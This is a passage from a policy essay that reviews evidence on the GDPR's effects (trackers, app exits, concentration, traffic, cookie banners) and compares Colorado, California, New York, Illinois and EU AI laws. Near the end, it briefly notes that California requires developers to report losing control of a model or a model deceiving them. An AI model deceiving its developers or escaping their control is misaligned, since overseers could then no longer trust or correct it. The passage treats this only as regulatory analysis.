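| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with at least one tracker address | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Median number of tracker addresses | 9 | 11 |
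| Median number of tracking companies | 5 | 5 |
| Apps with more than 10 tracking companies | 15.3% | 15.8% |

Kollnig and colleagues make no claim about cause, but if the law had pushed many developers to remove trackers, these figures would have fallen. However, code shows only what an app can do, so an app that waits for the user's agreement before contacting Facebook looks the same as one that contacts it at once. But few apps seem to have asked for consent. Li and colleagues cite a test of Android apps in which only about 4 percent had a sufficient legal basis for the tracking.

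The GDPR may also have reduced the number of apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 working paper by Rebecca Janßen and others, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the regulation and found that the entry of new ones fell by half. The paper argues, much as Peltzman did about drugs, that fewer new apps mean fewer successful ones, because nobody can predict which will succeed, and that users never learn what they missed.

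Some of the exits need another explanation, or at least a comparison with the usual rate of exit. Only 33.9 percent of the 2017 apps in Kollnig and colleagues' sample were still in the store in 2020, so apps disappear quickly anyway, and Google was removing large numbers of low-quality and malicious apps during the same period. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to other causes. But an app that left because its developer would not explain what it did with people's data is not obviously a loss.

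### Did the largest companies gain?

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. If three companies hold 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the smallest company closes and its customers split evenly between the other two, the shares become 60 and 40 percent and the index rises to 0.52.

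Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among websites' technology suppliers rose by 17 percent just after the GDPR took effect. Websites tended to drop small suppliers and keep Google and Facebook. A strict law could plausibly have this side effect, because a website that has to vouch for its suppliers may prefer a well-known one with a large legal department.

Researchers who studied longer periods found smaller increases in concentration. In the app study the index rose from 0.112 to 0.115, but when apps were weighted by number of users it fell slightly, from 0.071 to 0.067. Solomos and colleagues found the same few companies on top in all six rounds. Timing probably explains most of the disagreement, because the rise in concentration had also largely faded by the end of 2018, although Johnson and colleagues found that it persisted among advertising companies. The GDPR seems to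 have left the dominance of Google and Facebook roughly where it was. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped the law would weaken them, but it does not support the claim that the law created their position.

### Website visits and the fine on Google

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) examines whether people used websites less after the GDPR. It shares two authors with the 294-website study and uses traffic estimates for 6,387 websites in 13 countries. It compares each group of visitors the GDPR covered with an artificial group built from five similar groups it did not cover, chosen because their traffic had moved in step with the covered group's before May 2018.

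Weekly visits fell by 4.9 percent relative to the comparison after three months and by 10 percent after 18 months. Most of the later loss came from a drop in the number of visitors rather than in visits per visitor. About 55 percent of websites lost visits, while 24 percent gained them. The smallest tenth of websites lost 21.5 percent, the largest tenth lost 9 percent, and those in between mostly lost less.

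Another comparison, covering 1,104 websites outside the EU, removes differences between sites by comparing European and non-European visitors to the same site. Among the quarter of sites that depended most on Europeans, European visits fell by 19.2 percent relative to other visits within three months, while the quarter that depended least on them had no significant change. Sites with few European visitors may have ignored the law.

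Cookie banners were probably not the main cause of the drop in visits. The share of websites with a banner jumped from 38.9 to 61.9 percent when the GDPR took effect, but visits did not drop sharply then, and the share of people who left after one page hardly changed. The losses were largest seven to nine months later. During that period, in January 2019, France's regulator fined Google €50 million for failing to properly inform users or obtain valid consent for personalised advertising. The researchers suggest that the fine and the news coverage made people more wary of websites that collect data.

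That explanation is possible but weakly supported. The three-month window opened in late November 2018, about eight weeks before the fine, and anything else that happened in Europe that winter would fit the timing equally well. It also seems unlikely that many people stopped visiting a recipe site because they had read about Google. The paper's other explanation is that targeted advertising had become harder, so it cost websites more to find new visitors. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

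Vincent Lefrere and colleagues found no fall in total traffic, but they studied only news websites. People may be slower to give up a newspaper than a games site. In the study of 6,387 websites, entertainment sites lost 15.2 percent of their visits after 18 months, while practical ones lost 8.1 percent. The difference in samples therefore explains at least some of the disagreement.

### Refusing cookies, 2018 to 2026

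Most of these studies end before 2021, when regulators had done little about cookies. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) followed European websites for longer by replaying old copies of their pages from two web archives. Among 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both an "accept" and a "reject" option rose from 2.9 percent in September 2018 to 30.7 percent in September 2024. The study's software found only about half of the banners that a person could see, so the trend is more reliable than the exact level.

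A "reject" button affects users' choices, since removing it from a consent banner's first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points in an earlier experiment. Still, six years after the GDPR took effect, seven in ten of the websites studied did not offer both "accept" and "reject" options.

The first large improvement came in 2022, after the French fines on Google and Facebook over their cookie banners. The second came in 2024 and has no obvious single cause. Across countries, how common "reject" options were correlated more strongly with published guidance on banners (0.62) than with the number of cases the regulator had handled (0.42). Denmark had the highest share in 2024, at 60.6 percent, with no recorded fines, while Spain had 74 cases and a share of 43.2 percent. Slovakia had neither guidance nor cases and reached 42.7 percent, perhaps because its websites copied those of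 its neighbours. With only 23 countries, these correlations are weak evidence of cause. One of the researchers also works for the French regulator, although the data come from public archives.

The threat of a complaint can change practice without a fine. In May 2021 noyb wrote to 500 websites that used the same banner tool, OneTrust, and threatened formal complaints. By August, 42 percent had fixed the problems. Dimova and colleagues found that "reject" buttons spread at a similar pace on websites that used a vendor's banner tool and on those that built their own banners, and concluded that website owners, rather than the companies that sell the tools, had made most of the improvements.

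The newest measurements suggest that the banners have some effect. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) loaded 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries. The sites made 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers on average when visited from Germany and Spain than from the eight countries outside the EU. On 36 of the sites visited from Germany, leaving the banner unanswered reduced trackers by 48.5 percent. The comparison between countries is the best evidence against purely symbolic compliance, because only the visitor's location differed. But it measures tracking when nobody clicks. If a page contacts 20 trackers after "accept" and 10 otherwise, and four in five visitors accept, it still contacts 18 trackers per visitor on average.

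Yu and colleagues found that 28 percent of the sites showed banners in all ten countries. So some websites extend the European rules to everyone, but most show people elsewhere something different.

Counting trackers can also miss a change in tracking methods. Advertising companies have introduced "extended identifiers", encrypted codes that let advertisers recognise a person without a third-party cookie. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes them as partly a response to browsers' plans to block such cookies. Unlike ordinary cookies, extended identifiers can follow someone from one browser or device to another. A website could therefore set fewer cookies and still identify its visitors better than before.

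### What privacy staff report

An outsider can count connections but cannot see whether a data protection officer stopped a project or anyone deleted old files. To find out, researchers have to ask the people involved, and Li and colleagues summarise several attempts to do so.

In long interviews, four data protection officers at large Swiss organisations said their main obstacles were the lack of an important control function and a law that was ambiguous and hard to apply. The first obstacle closely fits Waldman's account, since a company can truthfully report that it has a data protection officer even if nobody has to obey the officer. In other interviews, 27 software developers tended to think about privacy in terms of security, so a developer might encrypt a customer database well without asking whether the company needed the data.

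Compliance also depended on an organisation's size. Twelve practitioners thought that compliance was reasonable and doable for large organisations but that smaller ones lacked the resources. In interviews with 15 British technology start-ups, researchers found that the companies' efforts were often misdirected. In a survey of Polish public offices, about 80 percent of districts said they complied with the GDPR in general. But 23 percent of municipal offices said they could not, citing a lack of money, management support and training, and a fine would not have trained their staff.

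Interviews can also explain what outside researchers find. Researchers who sent access requests found that many organisations never answered. According to *SoK*, a review of computer science research on privacy laws (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023), some large companies receive fewer than 100 such requests a year, and at some only four or five people have the access needed to answer them. A company could easily neglect a procedure it uses so rarely.

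In a more positive report, sixty-three experts on financial services in small European countries complained about the workload but also thought that the GDPR had improved trust in their institutions and made their procedures more consistent. All these samples are small, and people who work on privacy have reasons to exaggerate their difficulties and to defend their work. The interviews show how symbolic compliance can arise in a well-meaning organisation, but not how common it is.

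### What researchers have left unmeasured

Li and colleagues searched for research published between 1995 and March 2022. They found more studies of the right of access than of all the other individual rights combined. Consent banners and privacy policies were also common subjects. Very few researchers had examined impact assessments, security or the regulation's basic principles, and some mechanisms had no studies at all. There was little or no research on whether the GDPR had achieved its stated aims.

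Researchers have studied privacy policies and access requests more than how companies store data, mostly for convenience. Anyone can download a policy or send a request, but a researcher needs a company's cooperation to see how it stores data. Birrell and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 270 computer science papers, of which 87 percent dealt with the GDPR and only six considered laws outside Europe and the United States.

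Gaps in the evidence limit what anyone can conclude about symbolic compliance. The security duty protects people without requiring them to do anything, so it may be among the GDPR's most valuable parts, but hardly anyone has tested whether companies became harder to break into. The same is true of the duty to collect no more data than necessary. If a company deleted ten years of customer records in May 2018, a count of trackers would not reveal it. The evidence could therefore be missing large improvements as well as large failures.

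### Costs and benefits

Critics of the GDPR can point to evidence beyond the lost visits and missing apps. Pengyuan Wang and colleagues found that people clicked on 2.1 percent fewer adverts and that revenue per click fell by 5.7 percent. Goldberg and colleagues reported that online shops' recorded revenue fell by about 12 percent, though part of that drop, like part of the drop in page views, may reflect customers who were no longer recorded rather than lost. The burden is also heavier for small websites, since a large one can spread the cost of a lawyer over millions of visitors.

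Some of these costs are uncertain, and not every company lost out. Lefrere and colleagues found no significant effect on how much content EU news websites published. Miguel Godinho de Matos and Idris Adjerid worked with a telecoms company that asked 33,629 households for consent under the new rules. More customers agreed than before, with the share who allowed profiling, for instance, rising from 53 to 64 percent, and sales went up by 3.7 percent. People who already trust a company may give it more data when it asks for consent as the rules require.

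Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the critics, doubting that lost revenue should count as evidence that the law has failed. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and they argue that a high level of protection may be worth an economic price. They accept that evaluators should look at side effects, provided the research is sound. Their objection is a good answer to anyone who would abolish the law because it costs money. But it is a weaker answer to a small shop asking why it must do the same paperwork as a much larger one, because two versions of a law could protect people equally well at very different costs.

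Even the lost visits are hard to classify, because the statistics count them all the same way. The law has worked as intended for someone who leaves a website after learning that it shares data with 200 companies, but not for someone who never arrives because a small publisher can no longer afford to advertise.

The GDPR's benefits have no comparable figures. NHTSA could estimate that its car standards had prevented about 552,000 deaths, but nobody has a similar unit for privacy. The most careful estimate of tracking on EU websites is that a page contacts about 23 trackers, compared with 27 without the GDPR. A visitor would not notice the difference, and nobody has measured whether it prevents any harm.

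## What recent AI laws require, judged by the same features

Researchers have counted trackers since the GDPR, but nobody can yet count what AI laws have changed, because most of them have applied for less than a year or do not apply yet. Legislators have already made most of the choices about the seven features, though. Tracing one principle of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, notice and explanation, into law shows those choices. The White House wrote that people should know when an automated system is in use and "understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that impact you".

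### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and medical care. Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that used one also had to run a risk management programme, write an impact assessment every year and tell people about the system before the decision. If the decision went against someone, the company had to give the main reasons, let the person correct incorrect data and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal to a human.

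Reasonable care is a standard, but the legislature made it easier to meet by having courts presume it if a company had followed the Act's specific requirements. Lenders who used the official forms had similar protection under the Truth in Lending Act after 1980. Developers who discovered that a system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

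The impact assessment could reveal disparities that letters to individuals would not. Suppose an employer's software rejects 600 of 1,000 men and 700 of 1,000 women. Even if the employer sent each of the 700 women an honest explanation of her own score, none of them would learn about the gap. Finding it requires comparing the groups, which the 2024 Act made the company's job.

Companies said the Act was too complicated and expensive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* recounts that Governor Jared Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and then formed a working group to revise it. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have enforced the Act, called it "really problematic". Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, Polis signed a bill that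 repealed and replaced it, so no company had to comply with the original.

### What Colorado kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The remaining duties mostly concern notice, explanation and review.

They apply when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. Byte Back, a privacy law blog, notes that the old test also covered outputs that merely could have affected the outcome.

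Suppose a Denver landlord's software scores a couple's application at 41 out of 100 and the landlord turns them down. The Act gives them the following:

1. Before the decision, a notice that the landlord uses such software. A prominent sign or web link is enough.
2. Within 30 days of the refusal, and without asking, a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it. The landlord must also explain their rights and how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used.
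3. On request, a way to correct wrong facts, such as an eviction that never happened. They cannot demand a correction of the score itself.
4. On request, a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The landlord could meet the second duty by writing that software scored the application and that the refusal was largely due to the score. The couple would then know how the system had contributed but not why it had scored them so low. Under the 2024 Act, the landlord would have had to give them the principal reasons. The attorney general can ask for more in the rules that implement the new Act, and an August 2026 draft covered these letters in considerable detail. But the landlord only has to tell the couple that it is withholding trade secrets, whereas in the EU a regulator or court decides whether they can be withheld.

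The legislature defined human review well. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not default to the system's output, so an employee who just clicks "confirm" does not qualify. The weak point is the term "commercially reasonable", because the landlord is the first to judge whether a review meets it, and a landlord with 300 applicants for ten flats will probably say that reviews cost too much.

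Landlords and employers also know how much a score counted, while applicants do not. New York City's hiring law has the same problem. Colorado's legislature dealt with it by letting the attorney general write presumptions into the rules. Byte Back (2026) describes two alternative versions of these presumptions in the August draft. In both, certain facts would create a presumption that the output had materially influenced the decision. The company would have to rebut it, for instance by showing that the decision-maker had the authority to reach a different result after an independent review. Rebuttal would be easier under the second version, but both would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence.

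The attorney general is again the only enforcer, and violations carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of an extra employee, or about two days a week. That person could be responsible for every employer, bank, landlord, school and public benefits office in the state that uses such software. Insurers that already follow the state's rules on algorithms are largely exempt, as are most health-care bodies. People can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, but they will rarely have the comparison between groups that an impact assessment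 would have provided.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California covers only businesses above certain sizes, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only systems that replace human decision-making. A business falls outside the rules if someone who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's test covers far more systems, but people covered by California's rules usually get more protection. The notice must explain how the system works, and the business must either let the person opt out or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including for some hiring and admissions tools.

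### Objections and the xAI lawsuit

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, still thinks Colorado is asking for too much too soon. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general must adopt the rules before 1 January 2027, and a revised draft was due by 23 September. The draft appeared on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on the Chamber's behalf for at least a year after the final rules, a narrower presumption and a published estimate of the costs. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. The objection is fair, especially because Attorney General Weiser's term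 ends in January 2027 and his successor may take a different view.

EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked instead for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October. The consumer groups also have a fair point, since the legislature had already removed the parts of the law that companies found most expensive.

The most serious challenge to Colorado's approach was a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in federal court in April 2026 to block the 2024 Act. xAI argued, among other things, that the Act violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the Act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between racial groups or between the sexes, yet excused some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According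 to the complaint, as Gibson (2026) summarises it in *xAI v. Weiser*, disparities are inevitable, so companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the groups had equal results.

That argument raises a difficulty for any law that makes companies responsible for unequal results. But the 2024 Act required only reasonable care, so a company could have met its duties while some unequal results remained. Most of what the argument attacked is also gone, because Colorado's new Act contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Disclosure duties are harder to attack. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a judge refused to suspend a California law requiring summaries of training data, because xAI had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals.

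Even so, the suit may delay Colorado's new law. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge approved a deal to pause enforcement. Under its terms, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general may not even investigate violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after. The pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, which includes the new Act. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline for xAI's request at 11 June, but according to HR Dive (2026) the 28-day period for filing it could also start when rules are adopted. If the order still stands on 1 January and the court has not ruled, companies could break the new law for a while without risking a penalty. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* had suggested that Weiser, a sceptic of the 2024 Act, might choose not to enforce it.

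### Laws for the largest developers

State legislators have also written laws for companies that build the most powerful models. These laws go back to a different principle of the Blueprint, "safe and effective systems," under which developers should test a system before release and publish the results where possible.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping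 someone make a biological weapon.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The two laws differ most on incident reports. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York gives it 72 hours. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue under either law, except that California employees who work on these risks can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a serious danger. Once such an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

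Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can compare what a developer does with what it has published, and neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to make that comparison.

The California and New York legislatures both first passed stronger bills than the laws their states ended up with. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. New York's bill, passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law.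 Colorado also replaced a duty of care with a duty to disclose. Legislators evidently find it easier to agree on disclosure than on how careful companies must be.

Under California's SB 53, the developer writes its own framework and the state can punish it for breaking the promises it makes there. This has the same weakness as the FTC's policing of privacy policies, because a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising little. SB 53 goes somewhat further, since it requires the developer to publish a framework, cover a list of topics, and explain any important change within 30 days.

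The fines are small. A $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and about ten minutes of sales for one with $50 billion. After an accident, a developer would probably worry more about customers, investors and lawsuits than about the fine.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override the duties that state laws impose. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against such laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told other agencies to look for ways to withhold certain federal funds. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

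The Justice Department intervened in the xAI case four months later. In July 2026, after Colorado had repealed its 2024 Act, the administration put forward another proposal against state AI laws that specifically mentioned the Act, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). State legislators have nevertheless kept passing AI laws, especially on automated decisions, chatbots and deepfakes, according to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026).

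There is a reasonable case for a single federal law. A developer releases the same model in every state, so California, New York and Illinois are regulating the same conduct three times, with two different deadlines for reporting the same incident. But a company can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point, and most of these duties are cheap. This is harder for companies that make hiring software, because Colorado's and California's rules cover different systems. A federal statute with its own duties would solve that problem, but one that only cancelled the state laws would leave people with less protection than they have now.

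### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Article 86 lets someone affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies even if a human approves the result, whereas an employer might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way. Unlike Colorado's letter, the explanation is provided only on request.

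Most of the Act's protection comes from duties on companies. A company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and confirm that the system meets these requirements before selling it. For most of the listed uses, the company can confirm this itself. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

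These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as machinery, because the technical standards that would spell them out were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which still applied from August 2026, but it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, and the classification rule is in the postponed chapter. An employer asked for an explanation under Article 86 in early 2027 could plausibly reply that no system counts as high-risk yet.

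The EU also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which overlap with those in the American state laws. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of turnover. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

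| Feature | Colorado 2024 Act | Colorado 2026 Act | California, New York and Illinois developer laws | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Statute, repealed before it applied | Statute, from January 2027; a court order may delay enforcement | Statutes: California since January 2026, the others from January 2027 | Binding regulation; main duties from December 2027 |
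| Scope | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Output that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor | The largest developers | Listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| Precision | Reasonable care, with specific steps that count as care | Fixed deadlines, but review only if "commercially reasonable" | Fixed reporting deadlines; developers write their own frameworks | Broad standards, with technical detail to follow |
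| Burden of proof | Company assesses its system every year | Attorney general proves violations; draft rules presume influence | Developer publishes its own assessments; outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Company checks its system before sale |
| Remedy for individuals | Reasons, correction and appeal, but no lawsuit | Correction and sometimes review, but no new right to sue | None for the public; some employees can sue in California | Explanation, and a complaint to an authority |
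| Regulator | Attorney general | Attorney general, with 0.4 of an extra employee | Attorney general in California and New York | National authorities that can fine a share of turnover |
| Default | Assessment, notice and reasons without a request | Notice and explanation without a request | Duties apply without a request | Duties apply without a request; explanation only on request |

The table makes the EU look stronger than the evidence supports, because its high-risk duties are still untested in practice and the GDPR looked just as strong on paper in 2018. The American laws do better on default than most privacy laws, but remedy is their weakest feature. No law in the four columns itself gives an ordinary person the right to sue for money.

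### Making one vague duty enforceable

Suppose a legislature starts with this sentence: "People should receive a meaningful explanation when an automated system turns them down." An employer that rejects 20,000 applicants a year could comply by sending everyone the same paragraph about its commitment to fairness. Here is one way to specify each feature, with what it would cost:

1. *"An employer must explain a refusal."* Putting this in a state statute gives it legal force. Passing a statute can take years, and opponents can weaken it along the way or challenge it in court, as in Colorado. A governor could order state agencies to do the same within weeks, but the order would cover only state jobs and the next governor could cancel it.

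2. *"This applies if software scored, ranked or sorted the application before the decision."* The scope now depends on a fact in the computer's logs, not on the employer's opinion of how much the score mattered. The price is that employers have to write letters about scores that nobody looked at. The drafters would also need an exception for trivial sorting, such as by date.

3. *"The explanation must give the three facts that lowered the result most and one realistic change that would have altered it."* A recruiter can follow this without a lawyer. It suits a system that adds up points, but a language model that reads cover letters may not work that way, and an employer could ask it for three facts and print whatever came out. The employer would have to check the answer by changing those facts and running the application again. Some would give up a more accurate tool because they could not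 explain it.

4. *"The employer must keep the records needed to reproduce the result for three years. If it cannot, the refusal counts as unexplained."* The employer therefore loses if the evidence is missing. It also has to store the details of 60,000 rejected applicants at a time, and somebody could steal them.

5. *"An applicant can claim $500 in state court, once per refusal, if the employer does not correct the explanation within 30 days of a complaint."* If 5 percent of the letters were defective and everyone complained in vain, the employer would owe $500,000 a year. Some lawyers would hunt for trivial mistakes, as they did under the Truth in Lending Act. The 30 days limit that, but they also let an employer send bad letters until someone objects.

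6. *"A state office receives yearly totals and can test any employer's system with invented applications."* Four employees at $150,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, about 13 times what Colorado has set aside. If the totals were broken down by sex and race, the office could spot the gap that the 700 rejected women in the earlier example could not see. But the state might then face the same equal protection argument as Colorado.

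7. *"The employer must send the explanation without being asked."* All 20,000 applicants get one, instead of perhaps 3,000 if 15 percent asked. Most will not read it, and people who get many such letters may learn to ignore them, as they have learned to click through cookie banners.

A legislature that could adopt only part of this should probably prioritize the scope test and the records, because without them courts and regulators could not tell whether an employer had followed the rest. The $500 claim would be the easiest part to drop unless the state office was short of staff, in which case it would be the hardest.

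### Limits of the comparison

Lessons from credit forms and privacy suits apply poorly to catastrophic accidents. Before an accident, people who merely fear one cannot sue in a US federal court because they lack standing. Afterwards, the damage may be far more than the developer can pay. Enforcement statistics would not help much either. Suppose one industry has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 10 percent chance. The chance of getting through five years without one is 95 percent for the first industry and 59 percent for the second. After five years without a catastrophe, a regulator would therefore still have little evidence of which industry it was overseeing.

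For such risks, the burden of proof and the regulator matter much more than the individual's remedy. Reports of near misses could supply evidence that accidents cannot, but California's law covers few of them. Developers generally must report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if it causes death or injury, though they must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them. Requiring proof before sale also has limits, because a developer can test whether a model gives dangerous instructions for a known weapon but cannot test for an accident that nobody has imagined.

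However, the small number of large developers makes individual examination and open standards more practical. In 1973 the HEW committee rejected licensing partly because there were too many record systems to license, but a state could individually examine every company above a $500 million threshold. By Kaplow's reasoning, an open standard may also cost less than a detailed rule when it covers only a dozen companies, although Meta's case suggests that a rich company can profit from the delay while courts interpret the standard. With so few developers, a permanent team of expert supervisors could apply an open standard faster than courts would. But the team would deal with the same companies repeatedly, which can lead regulators to adopt the companies' views.

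AI also changes faster than legislatures do. Colorado passed its first AI law in May 2024, and its replacement will apply 31 months later at the earliest. The 10²⁶ threshold could become as outdated as the Privacy Act's test of whether staff look up a file by name. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computation, so a dangerous model might one day fall below the threshold. California has a state department recommend changes to its definitions every year, but the legislature still has to pass them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, which is quicker but makes the rule depend more on who runs the Commission.

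Finally, these four declarations are a small and selective sample. People remember the consumer rights of 1962 and the principles of 1973 partly because laws followed, while few remember the many official statements of rights that led to no laws, such as Obama's privacy bill of rights. Two of the four concern personal data, and three are American. The features also occur together, so nobody can tell whether the GDPR changed websites because of its fines, its regulators or its reversed burden of proof. None of the four was mainly about preventing a single disaster. Aviation and nuclear power would be better comparisons for that, because governments license a limited number of operators in those industries, inspect them and collect reports of near misses.
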